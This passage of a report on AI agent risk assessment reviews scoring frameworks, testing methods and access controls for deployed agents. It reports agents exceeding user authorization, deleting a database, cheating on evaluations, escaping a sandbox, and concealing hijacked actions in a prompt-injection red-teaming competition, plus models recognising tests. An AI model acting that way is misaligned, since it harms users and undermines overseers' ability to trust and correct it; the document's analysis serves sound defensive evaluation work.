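The result rises from medium to critical. The largest increase, from 2.1 to 7.1, is for an online assistant whose goals an attacker gradually changes. When the agent adds this much to the score, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the original flaw. This recommendation is probably the most useful part of the method, because it directs attention to the deployment.

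The safeguard multiplier, M, can hide a severe outcome. OWASP set its minimum at 0.67 because no safeguard removes all the risk. But M multiplies the whole score, so strong safeguards can reduce even a 10 to 6.7, and a flaw with such safeguards can never rate above medium. The water plant would score 6.1 based on one judgment that its safeguards were strong, but the city would still lose its water if they failed. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional. Until there is evidence for that value, an assessor can report the score with M set to 1 beside the reduced score.

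Adding up ten equally weighted properties causes a similar problem. An agent with full autonomy and powerful tools but none of the other properties has an F of 2. The assistant in the goal-manipulation example has no relevant tools, yet its F is 6.5. If both had a CVSS score of 2.1, the agent with powerful tools would score 3.6 (low) and the assistant 7.1 (high). The CVSS score will often offset this, since a flaw in a powerful agent usually has a greater technical impact.

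Small scoring disagreements can also change the severity rating. OWASP gives the water agent a 1 for self-modification because it overrides its own safety configuration. But the rubric gives only 0.5 to an agent that can change only its prompts and configuration, which would reduce the final score to 9.0. A 0 would reduce it to 8.9, which is rated high instead of critical.

OWASP sensibly tells users not to average scores across findings and to treat scores within a band as equal. But seven of the ten examples fall in the critical band, compared with three under CVSS alone, so the city without water (9.2) gets the same priority as the executive extorted with a deepfake (9.3). The method also requires a vulnerability to score, and there may be no software flaw for CVSS to rate when the helpdesk agent follows an outdated page and opens the payroll folder.

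### AURA: scoring an action

AURA, a framework from the University of Exeter, scores an action before the agent takes it, so it can cover honest mistakes as well as attacks. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes how a language model identifies the relevant contexts, such as an untrusted website, and dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility. The model then gives each applicable pair of context and dimension a score *s* from 0 to 1. People can review the scores, and the system prompts them for help when it is uncertain.

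The gamma score combines these numbers:

γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d)

For each dimension *d*, the inner sum is a weighted average over the contexts *c*, with weights *p* that add up to 1. The outer sum weights each dimension by its importance, *u*. Dividing by the total of the *u* weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. Under the sample thresholds, the agent proceeds automatically if the score is below 30, applies safeguards if it is from 30 to 60, and refers the action to a person if it is above 60.

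Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate this with an agent that browses websites and creates accounts. Before the agent submits a form with personal data to an untrusted site, AURA gives the action a gamma score of 0.58, or 58 on the 100-point scale. The highest-scoring dimensions are consent (0.80), autonomy (0.72) and reversibility (0.55). The agent pauses, asks the user which email address to use, and verifies the user's identity before submitting.

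Because gamma is an average, it can hide an extreme score. Suppose an action is scored on five equally weighted dimensions. Four score 0.1, but reversibility scores 1.0 because nobody could undo the action. The average is 0.28, which gives 28 out of 100, and the agent would proceed automatically.

Satta Chiris and Mishra address this by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread, using the weighted standard deviation of the scores multiplied by 200. In this example the result is 72 out of 100, a clear warning. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the spread is high. However, their sample thresholds are based only on gamma, so an organisation that copied them without the second measure would miss the warning.

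The weights can have the same effect. One suggested split gives 50% to universal dimensions, 40% to field-specific ones and 10% to risks specific to the action. If the action-specific risks all scored 1 and everything else scored 0, gamma would be only 10, even though those risks are often the ones an analyst most needs to know about.

AURA also stores its scores and reuses them when the same action comes up again. This saves time and money, but if an action wrongly receives a low score, that error could repeat every time the score is reused, causing correlated failures. Since the thresholds apply to one action at a time, 100 actions could each pass even if their combined risk were unacceptable.

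### ARC: scoring the whole agent

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, try to prevent averages from hiding a serious risk. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy, decision scope and authority over other agents
- action authority, system reach and blast radius
- reversibility and whether risk builds up over time
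- memory, data sensitivity, the risk from combining data, and the ways data can leave

For action authority, an agent that only reads or advises scores 1, one that creates or changes content scores 2, and one that can carry out full transactions scores 3. The assessor also chooses one of five autonomy levels, which range from the user directing every action to the user being able only to watch.

An agent is in Tier 3, high risk, if any dimension scores 3 or if the user can only watch. It is in Tier 1, low risk, only if every dimension scores 1. Most others are in Tier 2, and a moderate autonomy level can also move a borderline case up to Tier 2. The method includes an average score with a threshold of 1.5, but the average never changes the tier because it can't reach 1.5 unless some dimension has already scored 2 or 3.

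Liu and colleagues scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent. Six of them are below.

| Type of agent | Average | Dimensions that score 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 2.33 | Autonomy, build-up over time, memory, data sensitivity | 3 |
| Tool-using | 2.08 | System reach, ways data can leave | 3 |
| Physical, such as a surgical robot | 1.92 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | 3 |
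| Decision support | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | 3 |
| Transaction | 1.25 | None | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | None | 2 |

The average alone would make the tool-using agent look riskier than the surgical robot, and the decision support system look fairly safe. The rule about a single 3 prevents both errors. It also means an organisation can't offset the risk of irreversible actions by, for example, giving the agent no memory.

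But the rule works only if the assessor gives the score of 3. The transaction agent scores 1 for both action authority and reversibility, although Liu and colleagues define this type as able to carry out financial or commercial actions. Under their rubric, full authority to carry out transactions should score 3 and put the agent in Tier 3. They call Tier 2 arguably the lowest acceptable rating for a transaction agent that deals with customers, but the low scores are hard to justify even for a cautious example.

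The tiers are also coarse, so ARC is better suited to deciding which agents need a closer look than to ranking them. None of the seven examples is in Tier 1, since memory within a single session is enough for Tier 2. Tier 3 contains both surgical robots and advisory systems that read regulated data. Tier 3 controls include outside validation and sometimes board approval, which could be excessive for a simple advisory system. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find the method too restrictive, but argue that identifying high-risk features early helps products last.

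The helpdesk agent is in Tier 3 if its account can edit every group in the company, because its blast radius then scores 3. Limiting the account to one department would reduce that score to 2. To get the agent out of Tier 3, the company would also have to stop it from granting access to payroll data, since regulated data scores 3 as well. These changes would reduce the possible harm, which adjusting a weight would not do.

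### How well tested the scores are

None of the three methods comes with evidence that agents with higher scores later cause more harm. Satta Chiris and Mishra list several benefits under "observed value", including fewer unintended registrations, but report no measurements. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative and say that different users may get different results.

OWASP surveyed contributors in December 2025, asking them to rank its ten core risks. They ranked access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. However, goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten worked examples. The comparison is loose because each example covers only one scenario, but it shows how far a single example's score can differ from the experts' general view.

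The survey measures opinion, and its respondents had worked on the project, so it can't validate the formula. The average rankings covered at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this narrow spread as support for treating the risks as closely connected, but it could also mean that the experts disagreed or couldn't clearly separate the risks.

A company can test for itself how much the decision depends on who does the scoring. Two people score the same agent separately and compare their results before discussing them. If one puts the agent in Tier 2 and the other in Tier 3, their reasons are more useful than an average of the two scores. The test doesn't show whether either person is right.

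### From a score to a decision

IMDA lists factors that affect impact and likelihood but gives no formula for combining them. Impact depends on how much error the task can tolerate, which data and outside systems the agent can reach, what it can change, and whether those changes are reversible. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted content, and how much visibility the organisation has into a supplier's agent.

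Reversibility deserves a separate check because a total score can hide it. Rescheduling a meeting is easy, but it may not be easy to withdraw from a contract that an agent has signed, even though changing the database record takes seconds.

An analyst can make a separate deployment decision for each task instead of one decision for the whole agent. For the helpdesk agent, the analyst might reach four different decisions.

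| Task | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply from the help pages | The employee gets poor advice | Yes, with a correction | Deploy |
| Add an employee to an ordinary group | She sees files she shouldn't | Partly, but she may have copied them | Restrict to a short list of groups, with a person's approval |
| Reset a password | A stranger gets into the account | Partly | Use a fixed program that checks identity |
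| Change who can open the payroll folder | Payroll data leaks | No | Refuse, and leave it to staff |

Scoring should start with the worst plausible outcome. If that outcome is severe and irreversible, a low estimated likelihood is rarely enough to justify deployment, because the company usually can't confirm the estimate. If the company will accept at most a 5% chance per year of a payroll leak, and the agent handles 24,000 tickets a year, it can leak payroll data no more than about once in 470,000 tickets. After *n* tickets without a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/*n*, so the company would need about 1.4 million such tickets to show that the agent meets this standard, which would take more than 58 years. Removing the agent's access to the payroll group is much easier.

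For less serious harm, likelihood matters more. Within a few weeks, a company can measure how often the agent drafts poor replies and compare the time spent correcting them with the time the agent saves.

Simpler automation is the right choice when the steps are always the same. IMDA notes that fixed workflows may suit some tasks better than agents. A password program can still contain bugs, but a sentence in a ticket won't change the steps it follows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also suggest reducing or eliminating repetitive processes that have little value. If employees often request access to the same folder, for example, the company might give the whole team access and avoid most of the tickets.

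IMDA includes a similar exercise by Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software. Before replacing its own IT ticket system with an agent, Dayos scored each type of ticket by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves the lowest-risk 60% of tickets with the user, and a reviewer audits a sample of these biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

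The design is sensible, but the boundaries between tiers are less clear than the percentages make them look. Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier, which it describes as fully reversible, and "permission modifications" in the highest. Granting an access request usually means changing a permission, so a request from the employee who can't open the finance folder could belong in either tier. A wrong decision might go unnoticed if her ticket wasn't in the audit sample. An organisation that copies this scheme should define its categories by what the agent changes, not by what the user calls the request.

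Some risk remains after all the restrictions, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether this residual risk is tolerable. The decision should have a named owner with the authority to refuse deployment, and a written record of the worst outcome, the assumptions behind the estimate and the date of the next review. OWASP recommends a release committee for high-risk agentic tools, and a new assessment whenever the organisation adds a tool, model, memory store or outside connection.

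The record should also include who would be harmed. A company can reasonably accept the risk of losing its own working time, but it has less justification for accepting risks on behalf of customers or strangers, such as the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into.

### Low-risk tasks only, or higher risks with limits

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The limit on tasks would rule out many deployments before any scoring.

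Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI gives organisations more discretion. IMDA wants them to match an agent's limits and human oversight to its risk, so that they can adopt agents with more confidence. Singapore launched the framework in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5, released in May, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

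The difference is clearest in a case study from the Singaporean bank OCBC. Agents at its private banking subsidiary read tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. This data is sensitive, so the use doesn't fit the agencies' advice. But the agents work only within predefined workflows and make no decisions about customers, and people check and approve the results. Human approval of the memo would not prevent a data leak, which would still be serious.

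MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels. Agents with little independence go through a quick review, while those with more may need a review of the company's wider systems. MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not allow agents at the higher levels until that software is in place. If an agent comes with outside software, MSD confines it to that software by default.

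IMDA is stricter about OpenClaw, whose default settings are loose. It advises organisations to avoid using the product unmodified in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or payments. This advice is close to the joint guidance. They differ mainly on whether good limits can make a sensitive task acceptable.

Organisations already use agents in ways that go beyond the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The agencies open their guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical work. Some of this use may still be low-risk, such as an agent that summarises public documents for a power company. Mission-critical work is harder to reconcile with the advice, and the agencies don't explain how an organisation that already depends on such agents should comply.

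Widespread use doesn't show that these deployments are safe. In IMDA's case studies, companies describe their own systems. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate for the agent.

The agencies' rule has the advantage of not needing a precise score, although someone still has to decide what counts as low-risk. Singapore's approach is more practical for an organisation that already uses agents with sensitive data, but it relies on assessments that nobody has yet validated against outcomes. A reasonable compromise is to follow the agencies' rule by default and require a written justification for each exception. An exception would be easier to justify for an agent like OCBC's, which only drafts a memo, than for one that can send payments or delete records.

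## Testing the analysis before deployment

Until someone tests an agent, its threat model and risk scores are largely informed guesses. The owner of the helpdesk agent may believe that it asks a technician when an access rule is unclear, and that a sentence planted in a ticket won't change what it does. An analyst can check both beliefs before the agent works with real folders. This table lists the five main testing methods in order of increasing realism and, usually, increasing risk.

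| Method | Question it can answer | Main cost | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How does the agent compare with others on fixed tasks? | Computing time, plus staff time if the company writes its own tasks | The tasks may not resemble the company's |
| Simulation | How does the whole system behave over many steps, or when something breaks? | Building a model of the company's systems | Simplifications hide failures |
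| Red teaming | Can someone who is trying make the agent fail? | Skilled people's time | The result depends on the testers' skill and effort |
| Sandbox trial | Does the release version work with realistic tools and data? | A copy of the real environment and strong isolation | The copy differs from the live system |
| Limited release | What happens with real users? | Close supervision, and real harm if the agent fails | Rare failures may not appear |

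A test is valid if it measures what the analyst wants to know and supports the decision that follows. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish five kinds of validity in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their report covers systems of several agents within one organisation, but most of its advice on testing also applies to a single agent.

- **Content validity:** the test covers the relevant cases. A set of 500 test tickets lacks it if every help page in the set is up to date.
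- **Criterion validity:** the result agrees with a trusted standard or a real outcome. For example, agents with better scores later make fewer wrong group changes.
- **Construct validity:** the test measures the property itself and not a convenient substitute. The number of closed tickets is a poor measure of solved problems.
- **External validity:** the result carries over to other settings, such as from ten test folders to the whole company.
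- **Consequential validity:** the analyst has considered what happens if people rely on the result and it is wrong.

A test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A public benchmark may be good enough for choosing between two models but provide almost no evidence about whether either should be allowed to edit the payroll group.

### Benchmarks, and agents that overstep

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Reid and colleagues advise analysts to identify the abilities that matter in the deployment, look for benchmarks that measure them, and then test whether the results hold under harder conditions. For example, the helpdesk agent's ability to stay within its authority matters more than its skill at mathematics.

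In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents stay within what a user has authorized. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding a user's request and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task defines the request, what counts as completing it, and which actions go too far. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. The test environment doesn't block the forbidden action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

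The researchers ran every task once with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, but 19.1% of all completed runs included a forbidden action.

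Some of the tasks contained malicious instructions, so the 19.2% doesn't measure how the agent behaves without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks, with an ordinary pressure in one task and a malicious instruction in the other. The agent overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% with the malicious instruction. The malicious instructions were fixed, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones, so the lower rate doesn't mean attackers are the smaller threat. But an analyst who tests only for prompt injection will miss failures under ordinary pressure, which are common.

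Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see.

Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They built every task around a known way of overstepping, and most everyday tasks probably give an agent less reason to overstep. The test could also miss some failures, because it counts only the actions listed for each task and each run lasts at most five minutes.

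Other tests of similar behaviour give very different numbers. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models crossed a boundary set by the user in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs on security tasks. The only route to the goal crossed the boundary, so the paper treats these rates as an upper limit for tasks that also have a permitted route.

The wording of a test prompt can also affect the result. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code harmless requests such as tidying a folder. The agent never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1% when they removed only that passage. A benchmark that states the limits may therefore measure how well an agent follows written limits, while users usually expect it to work them out for itself. Stating the limits seems to be an easy precaution, though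 Replit's agent deleted a database despite a written instruction.

The harness had an even larger effect. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. The low rates came from OpenHands, which asks before it continues. If a company uses a different harness from the one in the benchmark, its model's score may be for a substantially different agent.

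A company can run existing benchmarks fairly quickly. The authorization test limited each run to five minutes, so all 6,864 runs took at most 572 hours of agent time, and a company needs to test only one or two configurations. Writing tasks for its own deployment takes more work, because someone has to decide which actions are off limits in each task.

### Simulation and planted faults

In a simulation, the real agent works in a virtual environment that responds to its actions. For the helpdesk agent, this could be an imitation staff directory with invented employees, tickets and folders. A simulation lets the analyst see what happens after the agent makes a mistake and keeps working, which a single test prompt does not.

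Reid and colleagues recommend configuring the agent exactly as it will run in deployment. Anyone who changes its instructions or adds a tool is in effect testing a different agent. As with paired bias tests, the analyst has to repeat each run. It also helps to reword the instructions without changing their meaning. If a small rewording changes how often the agent edits the wrong group, a low failure rate with the original wording isn't very reassuring.

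Simulations usually have fewer tools, shorter tasks and tidier information than real workplaces. An invented ticket might name the folder and the reason for access, while a real employee might write "still can't get in, same as last week". Adding detail doesn't fully solve this. Reid and colleagues warn that a complex simulation can look realistic in general and still be hard to match to a particular company.

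The report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and real use. If the helpdesk agent wrongly opens payroll data once in 10,000 simulated tickets and the analyst chooses a factor of five, the estimate for real use is once in 2,000 tickets, or about once a month. The factor should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy, but the report gives no method for choosing it, so the analyst should show the result for several values.

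Waiting for rare failures to occur by chance is inefficient. The analyst can instead create the conditions for one, for example by planting an outdated help page. Suppose the agent then opens the wrong folder in 30 of 100 runs, and the company's records suggest that one real ticket in 2,000 depends on an outdated page. The estimated failure rate is:

(1 / 2,000) × 0.30 = 0.00015

This is about one ticket in 6,700. A hundred ordinary simulated tickets would almost certainly have shown no failures. The estimate covers only this cause, and it depends heavily on the company's guess about its help pages.

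Someone also has to decide which runs failed. People give the most trustworthy judgments but take a long time to read thousands of logs, so testers often use another language model as a judge. Reid and colleagues advise checking the judge against a sample that people have labelled, and repeating the check whenever the judge or the tested system changes meaningfully. The choice of scoring method can change the result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs when a language model did the scoring and 15.4% when a fixed rule did.

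An agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions. Reid and colleagues point out that agents sometimes give a reason and then do something that doesn't fit it. A log of the group memberships an agent changed is therefore a better basis for scoring than its explanation of the changes.

### A red-teaming competition with 13 models

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail. Testers may act as attackers, but they can also give the agent ambiguous instructions or switch off one of its tools. A successful attempt proves that a failure is possible, but a week without one may only mean that the testers were inexperienced or short of time.

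In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Participants tried to hijack agents with prompt injections in material such as emails, web pages and code files.

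The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 with tools such as email and home automation, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and conceal in its final reply that anything was wrong. In one scenario, an agent looking for urgent emails marks one about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. A program checked the actions in most scenarios, and a language model scored the replies.

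After removing duplicates, the organisers of the red-teaming competition counted 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants hijacked each of the 13 models at least once. Success rates differed greatly between models. The scenario counts exclude four scenarios from an early trial round.

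| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 19,600 | about 12,000 |
| Successful attempts | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Success rate with tools | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Success rate when operating a computer | 16.2% | 1.1% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |

About 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants had at least one success in 13 scenarios, about a third of the total. The low average is little reassurance to a company whose deployment resembles one of those 13.

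More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all models, attacks worked most often in the tool scenarios (4.8%) and least often in coding (2.5%). The researchers suspect the coding scenarios were closer to the models' safety training because those scenarios used transcripts of real work.

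Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. But other parts of the design lower the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also met the concealment rule and counted as successes. A company that pays a criminal loses the money even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards. The rates also include many attempts by less skilled participants, and nobody could build up an attack over several turns.

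The organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Some failed even against the model they had originally worked on, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether an attack works. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, never worked on Opus.

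The 95 attacks that the organisers made public worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. A company that used this ready-made collection to test an agent built on a closed model would learn very little, because the agent would probably pass. The organisers will run the full set on request.

The competition had other weaknesses. Participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. Most models ran without extended reasoning, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off filters that normally add protection. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models had some of the lowest attack success rates. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so favouritism in the attacks is unlikely.

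The rates are also out of date. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has continued in regular rounds, most recently in August 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. The 2025 figures are better evidence of how much results vary between models and settings than of how a current model would perform.

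Few companies can recruit 464 attackers, but a small team that knows the deployment can try attacks that a public contest can't, such as a ticket that imitates a particular manager. Reid and colleagues recommend that red teams work independently of the developers, or that the company reward red teams for finding real problems. Otherwise, pressure to meet a release date can turn the exercise into a formality.

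### Sandbox trials and a limited release

A sandbox trial runs the agent in its release configuration, with realistic tools and data but isolated from live systems. For the helpdesk agent, engineers could copy the structure of the company's groups and folders, fill the folders with invented documents, and replay last month's tickets with the names removed. The trial can reveal practical faults that a simpler simulation leaves out, such as the agent repeatedly trying to grant a permission that takes ten minutes to come into effect.

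The trial needs its own threat model. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox in July 2026, and *AI Safety* (2026) describes other tests in which agents reached real systems or could contact real people. A helpdesk trial is much less dangerous than a test of hacking ability, but the analyst should still check that the test account can't send email outside the company and that none of its passwords work on live systems.

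In a limited release, the agent begins real work with few users, few permissions and extra supervision. Reid and colleagues recommend moving in stages from simulation to full use, so that early failures happen while the damage is small and reversible. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, the company should find out why before it continues.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Reason to stop |
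|---|---|---|
| First 300 tickets | Propose changes that a technician carries out | It proposes opening payroll data to anyone |
| One department for two months | Change ordinary groups after approval | Technicians reject more than 2% of its requests |
| Whole company | Change a short list of groups after approval | Its error rate is higher than in the earlier stages |

The company should set these limits before the release begins, when nobody yet has an interest in explaining away a bad result. It also needs a baseline, which it can get by checking human technicians' work in the same way as the agent's. If the technicians choose the wrong group in 3% of tickets, an agent that does so in 2% may be an improvement.

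A small release provides little evidence about rare failures. Even if the agent handles the first 300 tickets without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be close to 1%. This stage is better for finding common problems and mistaken assumptions about users, such as the assumption that employees won't paste passwords into tickets.

Reid and colleagues note that a pilot can hide problems because people often work more closely with agents during it than they will later. If a technician corrects a proposal before approving it, the agent looks better than it is, so the log should record both the original proposal and the final change.

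### From a success rate to a deployment risk

A success rate from any of these tests describes one configuration under one set of conditions. To estimate the risk from attacks, the analyst also needs estimates of how often people will attack and how much damage a successful attack would do. The Gray Swan competition provides neither number, since participants attacked all the time and no real money or data was at stake.

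Repeated attempts are especially hard to account for. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

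If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have passed 78% after about eight attempts. It took many more, which suggests that some test cases were much easier to attack than others. The single-attempt rate therefore understates the danger from a persistent attacker, while the usual formula for repeated exposure, which assumes independence, overstates it. The analyst has to measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly, using about as many attempts as a real attacker could make unnoticed.

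Averages can hide a similar difference in ordinary work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes running each task several times and calculating how consistent the outcomes are:

C = (1 / T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. Suppose one agent always completes half of its tasks and always fails the other half, while another completes each task in half of its runs. Both have a 50% success rate, but C is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. A company could send the tasks that the first agent fails elsewhere, but it would have to check everything the second one does.

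A success rate also doesn't measure how severe the failures are, which depends on the agent's tools and permissions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so a count of failures should come with a description of the worst ones.

Updates can make a test result obsolete, sometimes without the company noticing, as when a vendor replaces the model but keeps the product name. Repeating the whole test after each update would be expensive. Testers can reasonably keep a short set of the most informative cases, including every earlier failure, and run it after each change. Engineers may gradually tune the agent to pass those cases, so testers should add new ones and keep some private.

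Agents can also get good scores by cheating. CAISI has documented models doing this on evaluations, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked the company mainly to learn about a scorer. A tester who reads only the scores may count cheating as success, so someone should read a sample of the passing runs as well as the failures.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model could behave more carefully than usual if it detects signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an oddly convenient password, just as a person may work more carefully when they know an inspector is watching.

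In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked 12 models to classify 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

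This measures whether models can recognize a test when asked directly. It doesn't show that they think about tests while they work, or that they act differently when they do. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, though that assumes the models answered honestly. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a particular company's traffic.

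Evidence is mixed on how much a model's thoughts about being tested affect its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing such thoughts from a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect may depend on the model and on what the test measures.

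A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in deployment because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. The test would understate the risk in the first case and exaggerate it in the second, so an analyst can't correct for test recognition simply by raising the measured failure rate.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Counting such mentions is useful but incomplete, since Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes recognized a test without saying so.

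Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A company can make its tests less recognisable by replaying real tickets, and can compare the agent's behaviour in the sandbox with its behaviour in the limited release. If the agent asks technicians for help in 20% of sandbox tickets but 5% of similar real ones, the sandbox results are suspect, whatever the cause. For the most serious harms, the case for deployment should not depend on the agent behaving as it did in the test. Removing its access to the payroll group, for example, prevents it from using that access whether or not it can recognise a test.

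### What a test report must record

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that agent rankings and deployment decisions can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty, the running conditions and the judge. Others can assess a result only if the test report includes these details.

| What to record | Why another person needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning setting and test dates | The vendor may have changed the model since |
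| Harness, instructions, memory, tools and permissions | The same model can behave very differently with others |
| Filters and other safeguards, and whether they were on | They may be different in use |
| Source of the tasks and any left out | Easy or unusual tasks distort the rate |
| Attackers' skill, knowledge, time and number of attempts | A failed attack by a beginner proves little |
| Number of runs for each task | One run can succeed or fail by chance |
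| Scoring rule, and how often it agreed with people | Two judges can give different rates for the same runs |
| Every serious failure, with its consequences | An average hides the worst case |
| Signs that the agent recognised the test | Its behaviour may differ in use |
| Known differences from the real deployment | They limit where the result applies |
| Who ran the test and who paid for it | They may benefit from a good result |

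The report should also include the logs, or explain who may see them, because a reader may disagree with the scoring. Attack texts that still work need restricted access, but the report can still describe what they caused.

A statement such as "the agent resisted 98% of attacks" leaves out nearly everything in the table. Suppose the report instead states that two experienced testers with full knowledge of the agent's tools made 400 attempts over five days, with the filters on. Eight attempts changed a group membership. None exposed payroll data, but the test account had no access to the payroll group. A reader can see from this that the permissions prevented the leak, and that the test provides no evidence about what the agent would do with more access.

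## Choosing controls on access, approval and recovery

Limits on access still work when an agent behaves differently than it did in testing, so it makes sense to choose them first. Controls on individual actions come next, followed by ways to limit and undo damage. The table follows that order.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Where it acts | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or for whom | At login | Accounts and keys to manage | Someone steals the key |
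| Short-lived, narrow permissions | A mistaken or hijacked agent reaches too much | Where systems issue credentials | Setup for each kind of task | The harm fits within the permission |
| Authorisation at each action | The agent uses an outdated permission | In front of each tool | Delay, and a service that must stay up | Each step passes, but together they do harm |
| Approved tools and destinations | The agent uses a malicious tool or sends data outside | Harness and network | Keeping the lists current | An approved tool or site can do more than expected |
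| Isolation | One failure spreads to other systems | Around the agent's computer and network | Engineering work, and less useful agents | The barrier has a flaw |
| Human approval | A serious action goes ahead by mistake | Just before the action | Staff time and delay | Reviewers approve out of habit |
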